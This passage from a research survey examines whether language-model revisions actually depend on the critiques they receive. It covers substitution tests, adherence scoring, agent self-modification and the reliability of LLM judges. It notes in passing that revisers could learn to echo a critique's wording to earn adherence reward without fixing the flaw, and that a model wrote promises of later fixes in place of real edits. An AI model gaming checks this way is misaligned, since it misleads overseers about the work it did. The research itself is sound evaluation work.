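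This weakens the 2022 null result a little. Bai and colleagues also relied on one overall score from a preference model, so critiques could have improved particular faults without changing the score much. But that model was trained specifically to compare harmlessness, and a guide to shoplifting is easier to spot than an inverted condition in a program. It is still more likely that their large models could remove most of the harm without a critique.

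### Whether the critique explains the revision

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly for transparency, which was one of the aims of their method. They hoped to achieve it by having models write out their reasoning during training. Bell and colleagues later also described their *Reflect* method as "transparent" in the title of their paper.

A critique explains a revision only if a different critique, or none, would have led to a different revision. If the model would have deleted the shoplifting advice anyway, the critique isn't the reason the advice disappeared, however sensible it sounds. The case for transparency therefore conflicts with the null result for large models. Critiques that make less difference to the revisions are easier to drop, but they can also reveal less about why the model revised as it did.

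Despite the null result, the critiques may still explain some changes in the revisions, because wording can change while average harmlessness stays the same. A critique may well explain why the fourth grocery revision avoids mentioning the law. But a reader checking the training data would most want to understand why the harmful content was removed, and the critique is a much less convincing explanation for that, because direct revision removed it about as well.

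If critiques had no influence on revisions, a developer could not change the revisions by changing the critiques. Suppose a developer found the revised answers too preachy and altered the critique request to discourage preaching. The critiques would become milder, but the revisions would be just as preachy. The critiques could still show what the model noticed, and a reader might be able to predict the revisions from them, because the same model wrote both. But they aren't very reliable evidence of what the model noticed, given how many of them Bai and colleagues found inaccurate or overstated.

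Their other reason for keeping critiques holds up better. They suggested that this kind of reasoning might help models uncover subtle harms or unintended consequences. The removal test used answers to prompts written to provoke harmful content, and much of that content was obvious enough for a large model to remove without a critique. If critiques helped only with occasional subtle harms, the average would barely change.

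Another experiment in the same paper lends this idea some support. Bai and colleagues had models choose the better response in each of 438 pairs. The researchers had written 217 of the pairs to be more challenging, mostly with subtler tests of harmlessness. Reasoning in writing before choosing made the larger models significantly more accurate. But choosing between two finished responses is easier than finding an unmarked fault and repairing it. The evidence from Saunders and colleagues that models leave some of what they know out of their critiques also counts against the idea.

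A direct test would start with answers that still contain harmful content after a large model has revised them several times without a critique. The same model would then get the same number of attempts, but would criticise the answer before each revision. If this removed the harmful content more often, critiques would be worth keeping for such cases. They would also partly explain the successful revisions, since the model had repeatedly failed without them.

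## Replacing the critique with a wrong, vague or unrelated one

Revisions made with a critique may be better than revisions made without one for reasons other than the critique's content. Any critique signals that the answer needs work, and that signal alone can prompt a better second attempt, as the blunt remarks did in the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues.

A substitution test separates the effect of a critique's content from the effect of receiving a critique at all. It changes only the content and keeps the prompt, the original answer and the revision request the same.

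| Critique | What it offers the reviser | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Points about this answer | Nothing |
| Generic | A request to improve, the same for every answer | Any detail |
| Unrelated | Detailed points about a different answer | Relevance |
| Damaged | A targeted critique with one thing altered | One property, such as accuracy |

If the targeted critique leads to better revisions than the generic one, the reviser may be using its specific points, or it may just do better with a longer and more serious-looking critique in the prompt. The unrelated critique separates these explanations because it is just as detailed but describes mistakes in some other answer. If it helps as much as the targeted critique, the details didn't matter. If it leads to worse revisions than the generic critique, the reviser is acting on details that don't apply, so the revision causally depends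 on the critique even though the result is bad. Similar scores in every condition would suggest that the improvement comes from making a second attempt, at least on whatever the score measures. Damaged critiques test one property at a time. If the reviser does equally well after someone makes a detail wrong, it either ignored that detail or detected the error.

Kim and colleagues had Qwen3-8B revise the same first answers to writing tasks with a targeted critique, a generic one, an unrelated one or none at all. To make the unrelated critiques, they shuffled the output of their trained critic so that no answer received its own critique. Shuffling keeps the critic's style and the overall mix of critiques the same, and changes only which answer each critique is paired with. They also kept every revision, since discarding the weaker ones could have hidden the damage from a bad critique. The test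 may understate how much a reviser uses its critique, because advice such as adding a concrete example suits many drafts, so a shuffled critique can help by accident.

A generic critique can also contain more information than it seems to. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 reconsidered problems on which their causal reasoning had gone wrong. When told only that the answer was "incorrect", they recovered in 81.8% and 84.5% of cases. Adding the benchmark's critique raised this to 89.4% and 92.6%. The critique made a bigger difference when the original answer was right. Both models abandoned the right answer about 30% of the time when told only that it was "incorrect", compared with 6.1% and 14.3% when they also received a critique. These rates come from only about 49 tests per condition, but the drop for GPT-4 Turbo is large, from 15 cases to three.

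Without the word "incorrect", the critique's content made more difference to GPT-4 Turbo's results. The model recovered in 55.9% of cases with a critique of its causal reasoning and in 34.5% with an equally rich critique that had no causal content. GPT-5.2 did about equally well with either critique. GPT-4o judged the reasoning in these tests without access to the correct answers.

### Amount and direction of change

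In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) found a good reason not to measure a reviser's response to a critique by how much the text changes. They had a model refine abstracts repeatedly, using its own feedback, until each new round changed very little. They then compared further self-refinement with a round of generic, targeted or unrelated feedback from outside.

They measured how far the feedback moved the text with

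*E*<sub>shift</sub> = *d*(*x*<sub>feedback</sub>, *x*<sub>baseline</sub>),

where *x*<sub>feedback</sub> is the next version of the abstract after feedback, *x*<sub>baseline</sub> is the next version after ordinary self-refinement, and *d* is a distance between texts. To measure useful movement, they multiplied this distance by the gain in quality over the baseline, Δ*Q*, and counted any loss as zero:

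*E*<sub>useful</sub> = *E*<sub>shift</sub> × max(Δ*Q*, 0).

| Feedback | Movement | Useful movement |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | about 0.54 | about 0.09 |
| Unrelated | about 0.43 | near zero |
| Generic | about 0.26 | near zero |

Unrelated feedback moved the abstracts about four-fifths as far as targeted feedback did, and much further than generic feedback. The model clearly depended on the unrelated feedback, but it moved the text in the wrong direction, and almost none of that movement was useful. Generic feedback moved the text in the same direction as targeted feedback but hardly improved its quality.

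A related test suggests that random variation accounts for little of the movement. Wu and colleagues counted how often a settled text suddenly changed by an unusual amount. This happened in 7% of cases when the model continued alone, 38% with generic feedback, 71% with unrelated feedback and 93% with targeted feedback.

The amount of change is therefore not evidence of adherence. If a critique asks for one wrong digit to be corrected, a reviser that does so will barely change the text and will look less responsive than one that misunderstands the critique and rewrites three paragraphs. *E*<sub>useful</sub> only partly solves this problem, because it multiplies quality by distance and so gives the corrected digit a low score. It also gives harmful revisions the same score as revisions with no effect, so the near-zero result for unrelated feedback could mean that the abstracts stayed as good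 as before or that they got worse. Reporting distance and quality separately, and measuring quality on the aspect that the critique named, would be a better way to judge adherence.

The figures for the abstracts are best read as an illustration, because the paper doesn't report which model or distance measure the test used, how many abstracts it included, or who wrote the feedback.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on program repair, using hidden tests as an objective measure of quality. A model revised its own fixes for two real bugs from open-source projects, with five separate runs of ten rounds for each bug. On the first bug, generic feedback changed the code substantially, but the pass rate was 14.3%, the same as for continuing alone. The rate was 13.7% with unrelated feedback and 46.9% with feedback about the actual error. On the second bug, the rate stayed at 40.0% with either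 generic or unrelated feedback, while feedback that identified the root cause led to a complete repair in all five runs. The researchers chose these bugs partly because targeted feedback had made an informative difference, so the results don't show how often it would do so on other bugs.

### Choosing the feedback at random

A tester who writes or selects the substitutes can make them too easy or too hard to ignore. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, relied on chance instead. The feedback in this study is the record of a failed task. An editor, which is the reviser here, diagnoses the failure and then revises an agent's instructions or code. (An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks, often with tools.) The basic test has five steps:

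1. The agent attempts a set of tasks and fails some of them.
2. A random draw selects one of those failures, called the target.
3. The editor sees the evidence from the target and revises the agent.
4. The revised agent attempts the target and the other failed tasks again.
5. The researcher compares how often revisions fix the target with how often they fix the failures the editor didn't see.

He calls the difference directedness. For a single revision it is

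*d* = *Y*(*e*) − *Ȳ*(other failures),

where *Y*(*e*) is 1 if the revised agent succeeds on the target *e* and 0 if it fails, and *Ȳ* is the share of the other failures that it now gets right. If the choice of failure made no difference to the revision, the target would be just one failure among many, and *d* would average zero. The measure can miss a good response to feedback, however. If all the failures have the same cause and the editor removes it, every task improves equally and *d* is zero.

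He first applied the test to the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite agent code and a benchmark determines which versions are kept. Its developers had already built in the random draw. The critic, OpenAI's o1, was given the record of the failed task, including hidden test results, and proposed an improvement. A coding agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet then carried it out.

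Of the 145 revisions He could analyse, 12 fixed their target, compared with about 16.4 expected by chance. The revisions fixed 8.3% of targets and 11.6% of other failures, a difference of −3.3 points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). The test had roughly a 90% chance of detecting an eight-point advantage, so a large effect is unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one.

The design of the system makes this result less surprising. Its prompt instructed o1 to propose something that wasn't specific to the failed task, and the coding agent never saw the failure. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Much of the detail was therefore lost before the revision began.

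The system still improved, and its best agent in the main run solved 50% of the test problems. Simulations of that run kept the system's rules for selecting agents but used edits whose average effect was zero. Their best score had a median of 51%, so selection alone could have produced the gain.

#### Controlled trials with small models

He then ran controlled trials in which Qwen3-4B both answered reasoning questions and edited its own written instructions. For each edit, the model was given one failed question, its answer and the correct answer, so it had information it had lacked on the first attempt. Here the revisions did favour the question shown, fixing it in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

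Most of these revisions nevertheless made the model worse overall. Its accuracy on all 180 questions fell by 19 points on average, often because the editor had rewritten a line about the length and format of answers. Accuracy fell further with vaguer feedback, by 38.4 points when the editor was told only that one category of question was weak and by 35.4 points when it received no evidence, but these two conditions include only nine revisions in total.

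In another trial, He added faulty rules to the instructions. One rule required the model to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten. In five of six cases, the editor's diagnosis attributed the error to the use of this rule, and all five revisions restricted the rule and fixed the target. Another rule required counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". None of the 12 diagnoses identified this rule as a mistake, and six wrongly stated that the model had not followed it. No revision overcame the rule, and two stated it more firmly. The revisions thus matched the diagnoses even when the diagnoses were wrong. This is consistent with the revisions depending causally on the diagnoses, but, as with any self-critique, a single misunderstanding could have produced both.

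The second study is a strict substitution test. For each target failure, He varied what the editor saw: the target itself, another failure from the same category, or one from a different category. The editor could rewrite everything or only one section, which He selected using knowledge of the target. This table gives the percentage of targets fixed.

| Agent and scope of the edit | Saw the target | Saw a similar failure | Saw a different kind of failure |
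|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, everything | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B, one section | 69% | 41% | 31% |
| Phi-4-mini, everything | 28% | 18% | 26% |
| Phi-4-mini, one section | 35% | 32% | 29% |
| Tool-using agent, everything | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| Tool-using agent, one section | 56% | 54% | 17% |

Across both scopes, Qwen3-4B fixed the target failure 20.0 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a similar one (confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points and not statistically significant. The trial therefore confirmed targeted repair only for Qwen3-4B.

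The tool-using agent, which answered questions about a shop's database by writing short programs, showed no advantage (−0.8 points). Its failures within a category usually had the same cause, so a similar failure contained nearly all the useful information. A failure from a different category helped much less. The choice of substitute can therefore determine the result of a substitution test. A reviser may appear to ignore its critique only because the "unrelated" critique describes the same problem.

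A reviser can also learn where a fault is from limits on what it may edit. One planted rule caused arithmetic errors in Qwen3-4B. An editor shown a failure from another category repaired 8% of the new test questions affected by the rule when it could rewrite everything, and 65% when it could edit only the arithmetic section. A critique may help in the same way, by pointing to the right passage even if its explanation is poor.

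Seeing the target made Qwen3-4B much more likely to repair it, but an average score would have missed this main result. On new questions, the model's accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.9 points in all six conditions, with no clear advantage for relevant feedback. This may also help explain a 2025 result by Melcer and colleagues, which He cites, that automatic prompt optimisation worked about as well with deliberately wrong labels as with correct ones. They credited the gains to generic instructions and to keeping only the prompts that tested well.

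### Damaged critiques in training data

Replacing critiques can also show whether their content matters when a model learns from them. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller student model (Llama 3.1-8B in the main experiments) on critiques and corrections from a larger teacher (Llama 3.3-70B). The student answers a problem, and the teacher criticises the answer and writes a corrected one. The student then learns to produce the correction from the problem, its own answer and the critique. After training, it receives only the problem.

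For the substitution test, the researchers made three versions of a training set of about 10,000 problems, with the same student answers and teacher corrections but different critiques. One version had the original critiques, another had real critiques of unrelated problems, and the third repeated a fixed message that the answer was incorrect and needed a corrected solution. The scores below are percentages of problems solved, averaged over three training runs.

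| Critiques in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| Fixed message | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |
| Unrelated | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |

On the three harder sets of mathematics problems, targeted critiques did best and unrelated ones did worst. The most convincing gap is between targeted and unrelated critiques on AMC23, at about five of 40 problems. Targeted critiques beat the fixed message by 4.4 points on AIME24, but this is much weaker evidence because it amounts to little more than one problem out of 30.

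The equal scores on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, are weak evidence against this because there was almost no improvement for the critiques to affect. The student scored 85.3% before training, and even the researchers' full training run, with ten times as many problems, raised that only to 85.7%.

These results concern critiques as training input. The teacher had seen the real critique when it wrote each correction, so substituting another critique left the correction unchanged and could only make it harder to learn from. An unrelated critique describes one error while the correction fixes another, which may teach the student that critiques have nothing to do with corrections. The fixed message doesn't point to the wrong error. The test therefore shows that a matching critique can help a model learn, a possible benefit that the 2022 constitutional method gives up, but it doesn't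 show whether a reviser acts on the critique it is given.

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, damaged critiques in a more controlled way. Their critics were trained annotators who watched a video, read a caption written by a model and listed what was wrong or missing. A model then revised the caption from the critique. The researchers had a language model damage these human critiques in one of three ways:

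- To make a critique inaccurate, it added a false point or replaced a correct detail with a wrong one. If the annotator had written that a man was wearing black, not white, the new version might claim that he was wearing blue.
- To make a critique incomplete, it removed one of the corrections.
- To make a critique unconstructive, it kept the objection but removed the fix, so the annotator's comment became only that the man wasn't wearing white.

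Cen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with each set of critiques and tested it on new videos. They scored its captions with BLEU-4, which measures how closely the wording matches reference captions. They also measured how often it rated a revised caption above the original, which it would do half the time by guessing.

| Critiques in training | Caption score | Preferred the revised caption |
|---|---|---|
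| Human, after a second quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Human, before that check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% |

All three kinds of damage lowered both scores considerably. Inaccuracy did the most harm, but the table doesn't establish that accuracy matters most, because the kinds of damage weren't equally severe. For example, the instructions for making a one-point critique incomplete were to replace it with a statement that the caption was accurate, which is false and so goes well beyond leaving something out. As with the mathematics problems, the scores are for a model trained on the critiques, so they don't show how far individual revisions followed the critiques.

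The two Gemini conditions differed in whether the critic had access to the video. Without it, Gemini had to guess at errors from the caption alone, so its critiques could be specific but baseless. Training with these critiques gave the captioning model a score of 10.9, below the 12.0 it reached when Cen and colleagues trained it on captions alone, without critiques or preference labels. Giving Gemini the video raised the score only to 12.7, so the critic also needed to be good at finding the caption's errors.

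## Checking point by point whether a revision addressed its critique

Removing or replacing critiques shows how much they matter on average. It doesn't show which points a particular reviser acted on, which it ignored, or what else it changed. Finding that out means comparing one critique with one revision, in four steps:

1. Split the critique into separate requests.
2. Judge whether the revision meets each request fully, partly or not at all.
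3. List the edits and match each one to the request it carries out, if there is one.
4. List the requirements that the earlier answer met, and count how many the revision breaks.

Suppose a model drafts a notice telling residents that their water will be off on Tuesday. The draft includes the required emergency phone number. A critic who has the repair schedule points out four flaws: the notice gives no end time, lists the wrong floors, doesn't advise residents to store water, and opens with a long apology. The reviser makes six edits.

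| Edit | Request it carries out |
|---|---|
| Adds that the water will be back by 4 pm | Give an end time |
| Changes "floors 2 to 5" to "floors 3 to 6" | Correct the floors |
| Changes "Dear residents" to "Hello everyone" | None |
| Changes "shut off" to "turned off" | None |
| Thanks residents for their patience | None |
| Deletes the last line, which gave the emergency number | None |

The revision meets two of the four requests, so adherence is 2/4. Two of the six edits carry out a request, so the traceable share of edits is 2/6. The revision also removes the emergency number, which counts as one regression.

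The three measures are most useful together. A reviser that rewrote the whole notice might meet all four requests while changing many things nobody asked about. One that corrected only the floors would have a traceable share of 1/1 but an adherence of 1/4.

None of the three establishes causal dependence, which still takes a comparison with revisions made without the critique or from a different one.

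### Counting requests and edits

Adherence depends partly on how the tester splits the critique. If the end time and the floors counted as a single request for correct details, adherence in the example would fall from 2/4 to 1/3 for the same revision. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026), which describes a system that helps authors reply to peer reviews, gives explicit rules for splitting. A complaint that a method is slow and inaccurate becomes two points. Requests for comparisons with two different baselines also stay separate, because each needs its own experiment. The system merges comments only if they make the same core objection and one line of reply can answer them.

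*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes how to turn three evaluators' comments into a checklist of specific faults, leaving out anything subjective, redundant or contradictory. The remaining points are easier to verify, but a tester who applied this rule to the notice might drop the complaint about the long apology as a matter of taste, which would raise adherence to 2/3.

*LLM-REVal* (2025), a study of language models as reviewers, compared reviews of 22 model-written papers with reviews of their revised versions. Of the 133 issues that came up both times, 56 called for practical work, such as new baseline comparisons. A reviser that could only edit text could not do this work, so it would be unfair to count those issues against it. Another 117 issues came up only in the original reviews. The revisions may have resolved them, or the later reviews may not have mentioned them again,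 so two co-authors checked each issue against the relevant paragraphs.

Counting edits involves similar choices. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey, contrasts programs that match strings of text with methods that align passages by meaning. A string-matching program could count a reworded sentence as five edits, while a meaning-based method could count it as one. The share of edits traceable to the critique would then differ greatly between them.

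Even people find it hard to match edits to requests in long documents. *Metag* (Sundar, Chen and colleagues, 2026) linked reviewers' requests to changes in 137 conference papers. For each request, two annotators chose from an average of 928 differences between versions of the paper and agreed on about seven. One reviewer's concern about measuring training speed in epochs led to a change in a single phrase. The annotators chose exactly the same set of differences only 37% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement on whether any difference matched the request was 0.369.

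### An early adherence score

Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) used a simpler check in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*. They gave each revision a single score from 1 to 5 for how well it adhered to its whole critique. GPT-4 wrote 551 test cases, each with a prompt, a faulty answer and feedback explaining the fault. ChatGPT turned the feedback into two critiques, one detailed and one coarse. It also judged the revisions and was one of the three revisers. The other two were versions of the open model Falcon-40B that the researchers had trained on up to 1,000 human-written critiques and revisions. One of these, Falcon-I-CnR, had received more and better general training in following instructions than the other, Falcon-D-CnR.

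| Critique the reviser saw | Critique used for scoring | ChatGPT | Falcon-I-CnR | Falcon-D-CnR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Detailed | 4.99 | 4.90 | 4.86 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 4.97 | 4.94 | 4.85 |
| Coarse | Detailed | 4.94 | 4.89 | 4.77 |

Jin and colleagues concluded that their models followed critiques effectively and that future work should focus on writing better critiques. The last row makes the first conclusion doubtful, because those revisions scored at least 4.77 for adherence to a critique the reviser had never seen, almost as high as revisions made from that critique.

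Some of the cases were probably easy. In one, an answer about the causes of the First World War leaves out militarism and the arms race, and the coarse critique mentions only that a significant cause is missing. Many models would add militarism after that hint. In a harder case, the coarse critique mentions a minor error in an answer about photosynthesis, which the detailed critique identifies as six molecules of water instead of twelve. The usual summary equation has six, so few revisers would arrive at twelve from the coarse critique. If many cases were like this one, ChatGPT must have judged the revisions leniently.

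At least one test case is faulty. Its feedback criticizes an answer about climate change and farming for a closing passage on the need for a global response. The printed answer contains no such passage, so a reviser could satisfy that criticism without changing anything.

The score also leaves out unrequested changes, although Jin and colleagues tried to prevent these in their training data. They told the writers to address every point of the critique and change nothing else. In their example, the question is why hydrogen peroxide comes in coloured bottles, and the critique asks for more about the importance of proper storage. The revision adds this, but it also gives the actual answer, that dark bottles block ultraviolet light, which the critique didn't ask for. As with the food banks in the grocery transcript, an unrequested edit can be the most useful one.

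### What revisers do with repeated feedback

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, carried out a much fuller check. The name of the paper is also the name of its main measure, the share of tasks that a model solves within *K* attempts when it receives feedback after each failure:

Seq@*K* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> E[max(*V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*Y*<sub>*i*,1</sub>), …, *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*Y*<sub>*i*,*K*</sub>))].

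Here *N* is the number of tasks, *Y*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> is attempt *t* at task *i*, *V*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over the model's random sampling. An older measure, Pass@*K*, has the same formula, but the model makes each attempt from the task alone. For Seq@*K*, the model also receives its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

The researchers tested 16 models on seven sets of tasks. Across 26 pairings of a model with a task set, the gain from extra independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from attempts made after feedback (−0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.47 to +0.31). Using feedback therefore seems to be a different ability from getting a task right on a fresh attempt.

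The difference is clear in coding. The feedback here came from a test program rather than a model. The program ran the code and reported up to two failed tests, with the expected and actual outputs. The table shows the share of 40 tasks from HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, that each model solved within five attempts. The resubmission rates also cover MBPP Pro, another coding benchmark.

| Model | Revisions identical to the last attempt | Solved with no feedback | Solved when told only that the code failed | Solved when shown failed tests |
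|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 48% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The four models were within 11 points of one another without feedback, but the gap grew to almost 52 points when they were given the failed tests. A developer choosing a model for work that involves revision could therefore choose badly based only on independent attempts. In a simulation with ten trial tasks, selecting on Seq@3 led to a model that solved 96.8% of other HumanEval Pro tasks, compared with 70.8% when selecting on Pass@5.

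An identical resubmission has zero adherence, and a program can detect it without a judge. In one task, the tests called a function named any_account_below_zero, but the prompt mistakenly left out this name and only the feedback showed it. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code three times, then described the mismatch as a copy-paste error in the problem but kept the old name, and finally submitted its first answer again. Sonnet 4.6 corrected the name on its second attempt and passed. Its correction is also good evidence that the revision depended on the feedback, since the name appeared nowhere else.

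Other revisions change a lot without addressing the feedback. In one task, an assistant that advises on side hustles is instructed to decline unrelated questions, and a user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered, and the feedback was that it should have declined. In all four revisions, it still argued that painting was relevant and changed only the side hustle it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. All five attempts failed for the same reason. Adherence was 0/1, and no edit was traceable to the request. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback on its own answer, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

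To find out how common such cases were, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 list the requests in each piece of feedback and judge whether the next attempt met them. They discarded invalid requests, such as a test that contradicted the prompt. Of the 842 revisions they counted, 186 (22%) met none of the valid requests, 289 (34%) met at least one fully or partly but not all in full, and 367 (44%) met all of them in full. The middle group includes even revisions that partly met one request out of many.

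The revisers included Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models, and the feedback they received depended on the benchmark. For coding, it was again the failed tests. For AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complex instructions that includes the side-hustle task, it was a grader's verdict on each item of a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer. For DKR, which tests reasoning with specialist knowledge, GPT-5.2 read the rubric and wrote probing questions about the answer. All of this feedback drew on the hidden tests or the grading criteria, so the 22% isn't an estimate of how often models ignore ordinary self-critiques.

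Some models also needed several rounds. On DKR, Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its total gain on its first retry, while Opus 4.7 made only 33% of its gain then and was still improving on its fifth attempt. The two models received different styles of feedback, which can affect how quickly they improve. Qwen3.6 Max made 20% of its gain on the first retry in one set-up and at least half in two others.

### Meeting every request and still failing

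Revisions that met none of the requests almost never passed, and those that met some passed more often. But many revisions that met every request still failed, particularly on DKR and AdvancedIF, where an answer has to satisfy many criteria at once. Yen and colleagues attribute this to regressions, in which the reviser fixes what the feedback mentions but breaks something else.

In one DKR task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. It had access to the rubric when it criticised its own attempts. It initially failed four requirements: to flag damaging generalisations about groups (number 4), to flag discriminatory interview questions (8), to avoid rewriting content with serious ethical problems (11), and to use three fixed status labels (16).

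| Revision | Fixed | Newly broken | Failing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 to 2 | 4 | None | 8, 11, 16 |
| Attempt 2 to 3 | 8, 11 | 4 | 4, 16 |
| Attempt 3 to 4 | 16 | None | 4 |
| Attempt 4 to 5 | 4 | 11 | 11 |

GPT-5.2 fixed each of the four failures at least once but never passed. Its last revision addressed the only remaining failure but proposed rewrites of material it should have escalated. Some of the change in results may come from the grader, which became more lenient about the status labels in later attempts.

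When a task has this many requirements, even rare regressions matter. If a revision had an independent 2% chance of breaking each of 17 requirements, it would break at least one about 29% of the time. In the DKR runs where the critic had the rubric, the best later attempts failed 2.1% of the criteria that the first attempts had met. The rate for ordinary revisions was probably higher, because this figure covers only the best later attempt at each task.

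In coding there may be another reason. The feedback showed at most two failed tests, so a revision could fully address the critique by fixing both and still fail a third test that the reviser had never seen.

Revisers may also lose track of what earlier answers got right. When Yen and colleagues replaced the previous attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 percentage points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by 6.1 points on DKR, but hardly changed on AdvancedIF or in coding. The summary may have left out details that the reviser needed to preserve, but the study didn't test this explanation.

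### Whether the critic knows the criteria

Judging each criterion separately also let Yen and colleagues compare critics. They took the criteria that five models failed on their first attempts at 30 DKR tasks and counted how many of them the best later attempt met.

| What the reviser received | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| The task alone, for independent retries | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and a statement that they had failed | 34.4% |
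| Earlier answers and critiques written without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Earlier answers and critiques written with the rubric | 73.8% |

On average, critiques written without the rubric were no more useful than starting again, but the results differed between models. Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate rose from 30.8% to 42.0% with these critiques, while Opus 4.7's fell from 37.2% to 26.0%. With only 30 tasks per model, some of this difference could be chance.

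Access to the rubric doubled the repair rate to 73.8%, but the critiques can't account for all of those repairs. Independent retries repaired about half as many criteria without any critique, much as revisers in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests fixed many errors without feedback. Of the 63.5% of failed criteria that independent retries didn't repair, critiques written with the rubric led to the repair of a net 59%. The 59% is approximate because each condition began with a new first attempt.

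With the rubric, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 criticised their own answers, and GPT-5.2 also criticised those of the other three models. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 gave themselves direct instructions, whereas the critiques written without the rubric consisted of questions, so for these two models the style changed as well as the information. The other three models received questions in both conditions, and their repair rates still rose by 28 to 42 points. The critic's knowledge of the criteria is therefore a likelier explanation for the increase than the change in style.

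### How far to trust the judge

The figures for the 842 revisions depend on Claude Opus 5.5's judgments. Yen and colleagues developed its instructions using 14 examples they had examined themselves and 11 random tasks. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet independently labelled 68 revisions of these tasks, and the researchers changed the instructions where the two disagreed. They then stopped changing the instructions and used them on revisions of other tasks. They gave the judge the task, the rubric, the feedback, the attempts before and after the feedback, and a list of changed lines, but didn't tell it which model had written the revision or whether the revision had passed.

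Claude Sonnet relabelled 165 of the revisions as a check. It chose the same category as Opus in 80% of cases, and agreement beyond chance was 0.73 overall but only 0.53 on DKR. Opus settled the disagreements in a further pass, and using those labels did not change the conclusions. The researchers also confirmed that every passage quoted as evidence appeared in the revision, which rules out invented quotations but not generous readings of real ones. They had no human labels for comparison, and two Claude models may be lenient in the same way. Three of the revisers were also Claude models.

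The pass and fail results are a more independent check on the judge's labels, because the judge hadn't seen them. Revisions that the judge placed in the lowest category almost never passed, so that label is probably reliable. The highest category is harder to confirm, because a failure there could mean either that the reviser broke something else or that the judge credited a request the revision hadn't met. Such failures were common on DKR, where the two judges agreed least.

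The judge also counted a request as met even if the earlier attempt had already met it, as long as the revision still did. If a critic wrongly complained that the water notice had no phone number, a reviser that left the number in place would get credit for adding it. For these reasons, 44% is more likely to be too high than too low.

In *ARIES*, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) examined such a judge's errors more closely by asking GPT-4 to match peer reviewers' comments to the edits authors made in response. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missed matches, GPT-4 scored 27.0 and a human expert 70.7. In a sample of 50 wrong matches, 40% were edits that only shared a topic or some words with the comment. In 28%, GPT-4 ignored what the edit changed, for example by crediting text that was already in the paper. It also missed valid responses that were worded differently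 from the comment, such as a link to code after a reviewer asked for implementation details.

When D'Arcy and colleagues had GPT-4 write edits in response to comments on papers, 48% of its edits reused the comment's wording, compared with 4% of the edits by the papers' authors. GPT-4 also wrote promises to deal with part of a comment later or elsewhere more often than the authors did (21% against 6%). GPT-4 is far behind current models, but a newer judge that reads the critique beside the revision could still mistake repeated wording or a promise for a real change.

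Regressions are harder still to judge without a rubric or tests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues told their judge to check whether each revision had introduced new errors. But the people who checked a sample of the judge's decisions reported that they couldn't guarantee there were no regressions, because the answers were detailed and covered many subjects. A study like this may therefore report zero regressions when some were missed.

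One way to correct for over-crediting is to have the same judge also score direct revisions, written without the critique, against that critique, without knowing which revisers had read it. Credit for text that was already there, or for changes any reviser would make, should then appear in both scores and largely cancel out. Credit for echoing the critique wouldn't cancel, because only revisers that had read it could echo it. Such echoing is a particular risk when adherence is part of a training reward, since a reviser could learn to repeat the critique's words instead of fixing the flaw.

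## How revisers respond to feedback known to be correct

When a revision fails after an ordinary critique, either the critic or the reviser may be at fault. Researchers can rule out the critic by giving the reviser feedback that is correct and lists every remaining flaw, so that any failure is the reviser's. Correctness alone isn't enough, because a reviser can still fail on a flaw that the feedback left out, as with the unreported tests in Yen and colleagues' coding tasks.

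Such a test shows roughly how well a reviser could do on the same task if its critic made no mistakes. The critic needs more information than the reviser has, so the results don't measure how useful self-critiques are.

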